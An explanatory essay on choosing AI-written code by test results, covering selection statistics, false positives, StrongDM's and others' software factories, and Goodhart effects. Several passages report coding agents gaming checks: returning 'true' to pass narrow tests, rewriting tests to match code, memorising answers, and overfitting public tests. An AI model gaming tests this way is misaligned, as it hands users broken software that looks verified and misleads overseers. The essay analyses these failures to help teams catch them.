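# Choosing AI-written software by its results: hidden defects, security flaws and systems nobody understands

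## How software comes to be chosen by its results

In generate-and-select development, a machine writes several versions of a program and the developers keep one because of how it performs, without anyone having read and understood it. AI systems that write code have made this easy. Generating another version takes some computing time, while reading one properly can take an engineer an afternoon, so some teams now run the code and skip the reading. They learn how it behaves in the cases that somebody thought to try. Two programs can behave identically in all those cases and still differ in their faults, in how easily an attacker can break into them, and in how hard they will be to change later.

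### Agents, tests and reviews

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. A person describes a task. The model edits the code, runs it, receives any error messages as text, edits again, and hands back a result. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to copy short snippets of code out of a chat window, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Agents there now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

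Suppose the task is a small web service that returns a customer's invoice by number. The specification, which states what the program should do, might be one sentence: a signed-in customer sends an invoice number and gets that invoice back. A test suite is a collection of small programs that call the service with chosen inputs and compare its answers with the expected ones. One test signs in as a customer, requests that customer's invoice 1001 and checks that the total is £240. Another does the same for invoice 1002 and its owner. A third requests a number that does not exist and checks that the answer is "not found". A computer can run the whole suite in seconds after every change.

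Code review is the slower check. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. A colleague reads it, comments and approves it, and the change merges into the shared code only after that approval. Under that rule, at least one person besides the author has read everything that goes in. Practice was always looser than the rule. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cite earlier research in which reviews were mostly brief, with few reviewers and quick approvals. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) first reacts to unread code by asking how anyone can know it is correct. He then calls that a knee-jerk response, because programmers misjudge code they have read and miss errors even when they inspect it carefully, although some research ranks reviews among the better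 ways to catch bugs. Still, a reader can notice that something is missing when nobody thought to write a test for it.

### Three forms of the loop

A candidate is one complete version of a program or change that an agent produces for a task. The selector is whatever determines which candidate is kept. It may be a test suite, a score such as running time, another model, a proof checker (a program that verifies mathematical proofs) or a person watching the result on a screen.

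In the parallel form, best-of-N, agents make N candidates for the same task and the team keeps the one the selector ranks highest. The abstract of *The Software Factory* (2026), a talk due at QCon AI in New York this month, argues that because programmers can check every attempt against tests, "you can generate many candidates and keep only the ones that pass". If each candidate independently has a chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 30% and ten candidates, that comes to 97%. This is only the chance that the pool contains a correct program, and the selector still has to identify it.

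In resampling, agents make candidates one at a time until the selector accepts one. If each attempt passes with probability q, this takes 1/q attempts on average. The number of attempts affects how much a pass proves, but someone who looks only at the merged change cannot tell whether it was the first attempt or the fortieth.

In the last form, the loop runs in rounds, and each round starts from the previous winner. Anthropic runs a test like this whenever it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Rounds are very good at improving whatever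 the selector measures, but anything else about the winning code, good or bad, carries over into the next round.

### Four invoice services that pass

Now let several agents write the invoice service, and suppose that four of the candidates pass every test.

- The sound one finds the invoice, confirms that it belongs to the customer who is signed in, and returns it.
- The unguarded one finds the invoice and returns it without checking who is asking. Every test signs in as the rightful owner, so every test passes. Any customer who changes the number in the request can read somebody else's invoice.
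- The memorised one has no lookup at all. It returns £240 for invoice 1001, the right total for 1002, and "not found" for every other number. This is a shortcut, a way of passing the tests that does not do the task in general.
- The sprawling one gives correct answers and checks the owner, but it works through hundreds of duplicated lines, with the same lookup copied out for each kind of customer. A change in the tax rules will need the same edit in every copy.

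The test suite gives no reason to prefer the first. If the selector breaks the tie at random, the team gets the sound candidate one time in four. If it breaks the tie by speed, the memorised candidate probably wins, since it never queries a database.

The three tests here are visible tests, which the agent or the selector can use during the work. The team keeps hidden tests from both and runs them only afterwards, to measure how well the software really works. The memorised candidate would fail a hidden test that requested a real invoice numbered 2417, and the unguarded candidate would fail one that signed in as the wrong customer. Until such a test runs or a customer finds the problem, the missing ownership check is a latent defect, meaning a fault in the program that no test or use has yet revealed. The sprawling candidate would pass any visible or hidden test of its answers, because today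 they are all correct.

### CodeMonkeys: having a correct edit and choosing it

An early research pipeline shows how much those two things can differ. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from public Python projects, where each project's own test suite determines whether a fix is correct. The system did not use those suites to choose its answers, so they served as hidden tests.

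For each report, a cheap model first read the project's Python files and flagged the relevant ones. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then made ten separate attempts at a fix. In each attempt, it wrote a test to reproduce the problem and an edit to the code, then revised both over several rounds, aiming for a test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. The system ran every test against every edit and kept the three edits that passed the most. Finally, the model compared those three, wrote more tests to tell them apart, and submitted one.

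| How the system chose among ten edits | Problems fixed |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| A model compares all ten edits without running them | 52.0% |
| Vote by model-written tests | 53.0% |
| Vote, then a model that writes further tests | 57.4% |
| Perfect choice | 69.8% |

For about one problem in eight, the pool contained a correct edit but the system submitted a wrong one. The full selector performed roughly halfway between random and perfect choice.

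Ten independent draws at 45.8% each would include a correct edit 99.8% of the time, not 69.8%. The best-of-N formula misleads here because problems differ in difficulty. The model solved some on most attempts and three in ten on none, and more draws of the same kind do little for problems it cannot solve. Adding edits from different systems did help. When Ehrlich and colleagues pooled their chosen edits with those of four rival systems, perfect choice would have fixed 80.8% of problems. Their selector fixed 66.2%, against 60.9% for random choice, so it recovered a smaller share of the gap between random and perfect choice than before.

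Anthropic reports that models have now saturated SWE-bench, so the scores are out of date. CodeMonkeys is still useful because it measures selection directly, which very little of the later evidence does.

### StrongDM's software factory

A company building a new product has no answer key like the one that comes with a benchmark, so it has to create its own way of selecting code. The best-known attempt comes from StrongDM, where a team of three set out in July 2025 to build software for managing users' permissions across connected services. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the team's two rules, which are that humans must not write code and must not review it. Under a further guideline, a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement.

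The first experiment, with no code written by hand, did not get far until the team added tests. Then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy gives the example of a function that just returns "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite tests stored next to the code to match the code. The team responded by using scenarios, which are end-to-end stories about a user, often stored outside the codebase. McCarthy likens these to a holdout set, the examples that a machine-learning developer keeps out of training to check the model on unfamiliar cases.

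A language model can judge whether a run through a scenario went well. Because much of the software contains AI agents, the team replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, which is the fraction of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

Running thousands of scenarios an hour would exceed the usage limits of the outside services the product depends on, so the team built working imitations of six of them, including Slack, Jira and the sign-in service Okta. The imitations also let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. Willison (2026) describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, written after a visit to the team. Coding agents received a service's public documentation and built a self-contained copy of the service, aiming for full compatibility with the popular client libraries.

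Willison compares the scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, and also remarks that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed AI code. The comparison to a holdout set is a little generous, because a holdout set gives an unbiased estimate only while nobody uses it to make choices. StrongDM's scenarios may be hidden from the coding agents, but their results still guide the work until it converges. That makes them visible tests in the sense above, and many rounds against the same scenarios can indirectly fit a program to them. McCarthy reports no defect rates or incident counts, so the essay shows that a team can work this way but not how good the resulting software is.

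### How common the practice is in late 2026

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), a similar account published by OpenAI in the same month, describes an internal product of about a million lines, including tests, none of which a person typed. Humans may review its pull requests but do not have to, and an agent revises each change until all the agent reviewers approve it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, and an automated reviewer reads each proposed change before it merges. Anthropic's own retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers still direct and review the work, but *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites Anthropic as merging over 30,000 changes a day, with engineers reviewing the intent of a change rather than every line.

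The practice has spread well beyond the labs. *Is the software factory working?* (Cate, 2026) describes a company with two engineers where agents write most of the code, which is accepted if it passes automated checks. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) presents an open-source factory that turns problem reports into tested pull requests, and its makers use it for much of their daily work. Robert C. Martin, the author of *Clean Code*, announced in July that he read none of the code his agents wrote and relied on a series of tests and quality measures. Seemann, who quotes the announcement, adds that Martin has since retreated from part of this approach.

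It is harder to count how often people review AI-written code. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the largest public host of code, and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Only AI systems had reviewed most of the rest, leaving about 16% of the total with any human reviewer. In projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, however, people took part in reviewing the two at nearly the same rate, 30% and 31%. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) also reports similar rates in five projects, where 89% of agent and 95% of human pull requests drew a review or comment from another account. People's changes were merged without outside approval far more often than agents' changes were.

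More recent figures suggest that developers are reading less of the code they merge. Amplifying, which tracks agents on public GitHub, found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, a small sample. Jellyfish, a vendor of engineering metrics, reports that agents now open nearly half of the pull requests at the top AI-adopting companies. Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports a 31.3% rise in merges with no review, as quoted by Hyrax (2026).

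The presence or absence of an approval record does not prove whether anyone read the code. At the financial startup where Manji leads engineering, all 263 merges into the main code in the first half of October had an approval on file. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account, and the records do not show whether a person made the decision. All these field figures concern who wrote or approved a change. They do not include how many candidates an agent discarded first, so it is unknown how often ordinary companies use true best-of-N or resampling.

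### Code as a trained model

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras library for building neural networks, compares coding agents to machine learning, and the comparison fits the more extreme of these teams. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until it scores well on examples, and people then use the network without reading the weights. In Chollet's view, coding agents similarly adjust a codebase until it meets the specification and passes the tests, and people deploy it without looking inside. He therefore expects the familiar problems of machine learning. These include overfitting, where a program suits the specification's particular cases and little else, and "Clever Hans" shortcuts, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. He also expects data leakage, where answers slip into the material that the learner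 can use, and concept drift, where the program stays the same as the world changes. The memorised invoice service would be an example of overfitting and a Clever Hans shortcut.

*Inspectable substrate, not supervision, defeats the blackbox problem*, a note written in reply, objects that the comparison fails because people can inspect code. This seems right, within limits. A person can learn almost nothing by reading raw weights, but an engineer who read the code of the unguarded invoice service could find the missing ownership check in a few minutes without having thought of a test for it. The same engineer would need much longer to be sure of the sprawling service, so the strength of the objection depends on how readable the agents' code is and whether anyone has time to read it.

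## What a passed test proves when many programs were tried

A team that doesn't read its code has to judge a program by its test results. The chance that a passing program is wrong depends on p, the chance that a candidate program is correct, and f, the chance that a wrong candidate passes the tests. On a hard task, p might be 10% and f 5%. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are then correct, and all of these pass if the tests never reject correct work. Of the 900 wrong candidates, 45 also pass, so 45 of the 145 passing programs, or 31%, are wrong. The share is this high because wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones nine to one before testing. Someone who hears that the tests catch 95% of wrong programs would probably expect a figure nearer 5%.

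In general, the chance that a passing program is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

and the number of candidates, N, does not appear in it. When an agent makes independent candidates until one passes, that one is a random draw from all the programs that could have passed. This holds for the fortieth attempt as much as for the first. More attempts make it likelier that the team ends up with some passing program, but on a given task they do not make that program any likelier to be correct.

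Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact result for a selector that picks at random among the passing candidates. The chance of ending up with a correct program is the formula above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that any one candidate passes, correct or not (14.5% in the example). After 20 tries at the hard task, the pool contains a correct program 88% of the time, but the team gets one only 66% of the time. No number of tries takes it past 69%. With very few tries the loss is small. Two tries would give 19% with a perfect selector and give 18.6% with this one. (A selector that ranks candidates by a score follows a different formula, in which the reliability of the very highest scores is what counts.)

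Real test suites also reject some correct programs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, had tests that gave different results on repeated runs of the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. An agent can try again after a correct program is rejected, but such rejections raise the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the suite in the example accepted only 80% of correct programs, that share would rise from 31% to 36%.

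### Hard tasks and late passes

A team's tasks vary in p. Suppose a team has 100 tasks like the one above and 100 easy ones with p at 90%, and f is 5% for all of them. An agent may try each task up to a set number of times and hands in the first program that passes. In the last column of the table, each correct program adds one unit of value and each wrong one subtracts four.

| Tries allowed per task | Correct programs | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Net value |
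|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 80 |
| 2 | 117 | 9 | 7% | 82 |
| 5 | 137 | 17 | 11% | 67 |
| 20 | 165 | 30 | 15% | 44 |

Nearly all the easy tasks pass within two tries. After that, almost every new pass comes from a hard task, where 31% of passing programs are wrong. Going from one try to 20 yields 65 more correct programs but multiplies the number of wrong ones by six. Twenty tries are better than one if the harm from a wrong program is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, the best limit is two tries.

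So if nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard, the attempt number helps predict whether a passing program is wrong. In this mix of tasks, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 5% of the time. The figure rises to 19% for the second attempt and 29% for the third, because after earlier failures the task is probably a hard one.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, and human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of the answers wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same rechecking task put the figure for five to eight attempts at only 24% and 13%. We can infer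 little about error rates in code from these percentages, because the checkers are different, but the share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts, as the arithmetic predicts.

### Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's experiments

In 2024, Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite problems that an open model solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the project's own tests, so the experiment could not distinguish wrong fixes that passed from correct ones.

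Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used different tests to choose programs and to mark them. They took tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises that other researchers had since given much more thorough tests. They selected programs with the original tests and counted a program as correct if it passed the full extended set, which served as hidden tests. The models ranged from small open ones, such as CodeGen and Code Llama 7B, to GPT-4o, a leading model of the time. Each generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. After dropping tasks with faulty tests, the researchers had 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

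Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Across several model families, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell almost linearly as the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose. These wrong programs limit the accuracy a model can reach when the original tests select the program, even with unlimited attempts. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Much of the problem came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

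The researchers also read ten of the false positives. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model had written a function that also removed their decimals. The function passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Latent defects in working products are usually ordinary bugs like these.

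Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and therefore write more fragile programs. At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model that writes correct programs less often will have more wrong programs among its passes, even if each wrong program is no likelier to pass than another model's. Iyengar's later measurements on HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests point towards this simpler explanation, because stronger models made fewer mistakes but a larger fraction of their wrong programs passed the tests.

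In a second experiment, on HumanEval, the Princeton group penalized false positives. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost between zero and eight points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. The group computed the average score for every limit up to 200 tries. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. If the penalty is high enough, the best number of tries is zero, which means the model is not worth using for the task. At low penalties, the best limit varied more between models. Extra tries quickly added wrong programs that passed for Llama 3.1 70B, but did so much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore benefit from many more tries. The researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

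Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how much less a passed test can prove on harder tasks. The model was right at least half the time on 58% of the tasks, averaging 87% on those and 13% on the rest. A quarter of its wrong programs passed the original tests. By the formula, 4% of passing programs are wrong on the easier tasks and 63% on the harder ones. Another try at a task is worthwhile only while the harm from a wrong program, divided by the benefit of a correct one, stays below p / ((1 − p)f). For this model's harder tasks that limit is 0.6, so a wrong program would have to do less than 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which few teams could say of software their customers use.

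The false positives also had poorer style. Stroebl and colleagues told the models to follow two naming conventions, keep to limits on the length of lines and functions, and comment every line. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than programs that passed all the tests, on every measure and across models. Few experiments look at selection and code quality together, so this one is valuable, but the rules are superficial, and the researchers only speculate that simplicity and modularity would follow the same pattern. The experiment also compares wrong programs with correct ones, so it gives no reason to expect a correct program to be tidy, and the invoice service was correct but sprawling.

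All of this is direct evidence about selection, though it comes from small exercises and models that are now long out of date. People wrote the tests used to select the programs. Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model also writes the tests, which may then share the code's mistakes.

### The rule of three

Most large programs contain some faults, and a customer cares more about how often a program fails in use than about whether it is entirely correct. By a simple statistical rule, if a program passes n random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs. Three hundred passes bound the failure rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

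A program that fails on a fraction q of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − q)^n, which is about 5% when q is 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass them all, so if a program does pass, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 3/n.

The tests must be a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, and somebody must know the right answer to each. Few hand-written test suites are random samples of this kind. Another 3,000 tests like the invoice service's three would not show what happens when the wrong customer signs in.

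A third condition, easier to overlook, is that the team must not have picked the program because it passed. Suppose agents write 100 candidates that each fail on 1% of inputs, but not the same inputs, so their test results are independent. Each candidate has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests, which is the small risk of error that the rule allows for. The chance that at least one of the hundred passes is 1 − (1 − 0.049)^100, or 99%, and on average about five will pass. The team keeps one of these and sees 300 passes out of 300, as it would with a far better program. Even if every candidate failed on 1.5% of inputs, there would be a 66% chance that at least one passed all the tests.

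If the team knows how many candidates it tried, it can correct for having tried more than one. To keep the overall risk of error at 5% with N candidates, it has to replace the 3 in the rule of three with 3 plus the natural logarithm of N. For 100 candidates, that makes 7.6. The 300 passes then support a bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate, and getting back to 1% takes about 760 passes. This penalty is fairly mild, but the correction assumes that the agents wrote the candidates without seeing the test results. When an agent has revised its code after each failure, as coding agents normally do, there is no clear N to use, so the team needs fresh random tests, which it runs once on the final program.

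N dropped out of the formula for p and f because that formula starts from knowledge of how good the candidates were before testing. N matters so much here because the rule of three is for people without that knowledge, who rely on the fact that a bad program would rarely have a clean run. With a hundred candidates, they should expect some bad program to have one.

Engineers faced a version of this problem with nuclear reactors in the 1990s. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a program for safely shutting down a reactor. The target was less than one failure per 1,000 demands, and 4,603 simulated demands without a failure would establish that with 99% confidence. One proposal for a program that failed partway was to fix the fault and repeat the whole test. Littlewood and Wright point out that even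 a program nobody fixes will eventually pass if testers repeat the test often enough, although each repeat gives it no credit for the demands it handled before.

Their alternative counts each failure as evidence against the program that later successes have to outweigh. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired program must handle 5,635 further demands without a failure. If it comes on the first demand, the number is 6,634. A program that has failed nine times needs 18,778 demands in total. They add that the first program's failure might need to count even against a completely new replacement, because it suggests that the developers are not very good or that the problem is difficult. Resampling doesn't count earlier programs' failures against a new candidate.

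### Reliability that no test can establish

Some reliability targets are too strict to confirm by testing, even with a single candidate program and perfectly random tests. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Removing bugs one by one and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. For one program with good records, the trend implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

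Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for another t. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing or a strong prior reason to trust the program. One possible reason is the record of the method used to develop it. If the method has succeeded on all n previous projects, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is about 92%, and only if the eleventh project resembles the others. They also cite records from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so a defect like that could survive almost any test a team might run.

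When candidate programs are easy to produce, one option is to run three side by side and use the majority answer. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written separately by human programmers, on a million inputs. Far more versions failed together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. Using separate versions still helped, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent. Candidates from a single model are presumably less likely to fail independently than programs written by 27 people, because they share the same training.

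Most business software needs far less testing than this. If an invoice service is allowed to fail on one request in 10,000, the rule of three requires about 30,000 random requests without a failure. A computer can run those quickly, but it is harder to know the right answer to every one.

### What stronger models and better tests change

Stronger models raise p and better tests lower f, so the examples above may be too pessimistic. This table uses the formula to show how much each change reduces the share of passing programs that are wrong.

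| Chance that a candidate is correct (p) | f = 25% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If p is the chance that a program is correct and f is the chance that a wrong program passes the tests, the odds that a passing program is correct are p/(1 − p) divided by f. A fivefold cut in f therefore improves the odds fivefold, however hard the task is. Raising p from 10% to 50% improves them ninefold, and so does raising it from 50% to 90%. When a model is right nine times in ten, most passing programs are correct even if the tests are poor, and the model seldom needs a second try.

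Iyengar found that f rises with capability, which offsets a little of this gain. If f doubled to 10% as p went from 10% to 50%, the wrong share would be 9% instead of 5%, still far below the original 31%. A bigger problem is that people give stronger models harder work. p is low on any task at the limit of a model's ability, and teams are most tempted to allow many tries on those tasks. The top rows of the table will therefore probably stay relevant, even as tasks that used to be hard move to the bottom row.

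*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added machine-generated tests to a sample of 300 programming problems and measured f, the share of known-wrong solutions that still passed. The average f fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, and f did not rise on any problem. If 10% of the programs tried are correct (p = 10%), a change of that size would cut the share of passing programs that are wrong from 43% to 16%. However, f was still above 5% on 27 problems, down from 81. On 134 of the 257 problems that received new tests, those tests also failed some solutions that had counted as correct. Some of those solutions had real bugs, but some of the new tests were invalid, so generated tests need checking too.

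Passing a handful of tests proves much less. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on CodeContests problems. Of the programs that passed one randomly chosen test, 86% were wrong for one model and 80% for the other. Of those that passed ten tests, 60% and 51% were still wrong. The models were weak and the problems hard, which puts these figures near the top of the table. Running the full test suites cost about $28 per 100,000 programs, compared with $0.69 for running ten tests on each. For single-file programs like these, the saving is too small to justify skipping tests. The suites of large projects can cost far more to run, which makes using only a subset more tempting.

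The most encouraging figures come from problems with tests designed to catch wrong answers. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) uses such tests for bug fixes to competition problems. Among 216 fixes that passed but differed from the reference solution, a check found four wrong ones (1.85%). For code written from scratch on problems from the same source, the paper cites a figure of 6.5% in a sample of 101. Both figures are shares of passing programs, so they reflect the models' ability as well as the quality of the tests, and neither gives f by itself. They do show that a pass can be strong evidence when the models are capable and the tests are designed to catch wrong answers.

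Checks tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second kind of check helps less than it would if the two were independent. Two independent checks that each let through 5% of wrong programs would together let through 0.25%, and the wrong share in the first example would fall from 31% to 2%. However, Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A proof checker can bring f close to zero, but only for properties that somebody has stated formally.

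The value of f also depends on the kind of fault. A suite may catch 99% of wrong totals and still let through every program with no ownership check, as the invoice service's three tests did. For that fault, f is 100% and the formula reduces to p, so passing any number of these tests doesn't change the chance that the check is present.

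## What selection does to qualities nobody measures

Unlike the invoice service's ownership check, some unmeasured qualities change under selection because they tend to rise or fall with something the selector measures. Suppose agents write 16 candidates for a job that imports customer records, and the team keeps the fastest without judging readability. The winner will probably be more readable than average if the fast candidates tend to be the readable ones, and less readable if speed tends to come from tangled code.

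### Correlation with the score

Assume that the score and the quality follow a joint normal distribution, so that each forms a bell curve and a single correlation describes how they vary together. Keeping the best of N candidates then moves the quality, on average, by

r × σ × m

where r is the correlation between quality and score, σ is the standard deviation of the quality among the candidates, and m is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning score is, on average, m standard deviations above the mean score. A candidate whose score is k standard deviations above the mean has a quality that is, on average, r × k standard deviations above its own mean. Putting the two together gives the formula.

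For 16 candidates, m is 1.77.

| Correlation of readability with speed | Average change in readability | Chance that the fastest candidate is less readable than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% |
| +0.2 | up 0.35 standard deviations | 36% |
| −0.2 | down 0.35 standard deviations | 64% |

A team would struggle to notice a correlation of −0.2, since more than a third of its winners would still be more readable than average. The loss grows slowly as the team adds candidates. With 1,000 of them, m is 3.24, and the loss at −0.2 is 0.65 standard deviations.

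Adding rounds lowers readability much more than adding candidates does, because each round starts from the previous winner and the changes add up. If candidates vary as much around the previous winner in every round as they did at the start, and the correlation stays at −0.2, ten rounds of 16 candidates lower readability by 3.5 standard deviations, while one batch of 160 lowers it by 0.53. Real programs will not follow this pattern for long, because gains in speed run out, but a correlation too weak to notice in one choice could matter a great deal over many rounds.

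A test suite that only passes or fails programs needs a different formula. If a share s of candidates pass, keeping a random passing one changes the unmeasured quality, on average, by (1 − s) times the average gap between passing and failing candidates. When half pass and the passing ones are 0.3 standard deviations more readable than the failing ones, the gain is 0.15 standard deviations. The number of tries doesn't matter, for the same reason it dropped out of the formula for correctness.

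In both versions, the candidates being compared must be for the same task. Programs for easy tasks may be both short and usually correct, but a team that needs a program for a hard task can't choose one of them.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection also favors programs that score well by luck. Suppose that a timing run gives each program's true speed plus a random error, and that the errors vary as much across the candidates as the true speeds do. The measured speed of the fastest of 100 will then exceed the average by 3.55 standard deviations of true speed. Half of this lead, 1.77 standard deviations, is real, and the other half is timing error. The split is the same for the best of ten or of 1,000. The team still gets a faster program, but only half the improvement that the timings suggested. It would have gained about as much by choosing among 16 candidates with error-free timings.

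James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof, which assumes only that estimates are right on average, not that they follow a bell curve. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much. Since the error on the truly best option averages zero, the error on the option that looks best averages zero or more.

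The optimizer's curse is worst when the options hardly differ. If the options have identical true values and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1 instead, the average overestimate falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced the 0.22 printed in their original paper. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, it is 0.21, and the chance of picking the best option is 92%. Candidates that one model writes for one task may well be close to each other in true quality, in which case the top scorer is mostly determined by luck. Errors that all the candidates share, such as those caused by a slow machine, do less harm because they don't change the ranking.

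One remedy is to expect a smaller lead than the one measured. In the timing example, a team that halves every lead will be right on average. Another remedy is to measure the winner again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the bias disappears if the second measurement has its own independent error and plays no part in the choice. Repeating the same test may not meet that condition. Timing the import job again removes the luck of the first run, but if the benchmark contains only small files, a second run still won't measure how the software handles large ones.

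In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found something like the curse in practice. They recorded 121 runs in which language models rewrote programs over 100 rounds and a scoring program guided which versions to build on. Ten of the 16 tasks came from programming contests with both public and private tests. The researchers took programs that had set new public records during 30 of the runs and scored them again on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, as both systems' public scores improved, one system's rating on the private tests rose by 1,606 points and another's fell by 1,610. This is direct evidence about selection, and the curse alone would not produce a fall that large, because luck makes a gain look too big but does not make the program worse.

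### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal. It calls the optimizer's curse regressional Goodhart, and models the measure M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Any inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, and describes this kind as the easiest to correct for, because statistics can estimate how much of a candidate's lead is noise.

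Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors candidates so extreme that the usual relationship between the measured quality and an unmeasured one no longer holds. Among ordinary versions of the import job, the faster ones may also be clearer, because they do less unnecessary work. The very fastest may owe their speed to packing data into odd layouts that suit one processor. Readability would then rise with speed over most of the range but fall at the top, and anyone relying on a correlation measured on ordinary versions would wrongly expect the fastest one to be especially readable.

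In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Engineers who understand their code may write more comments, but telling an agent to double the number of comments doesn't make anyone understand the code better. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the measure or the way people use it. A coding agent can cause this kind of failure if it works to pass the tests when its users want a working program.

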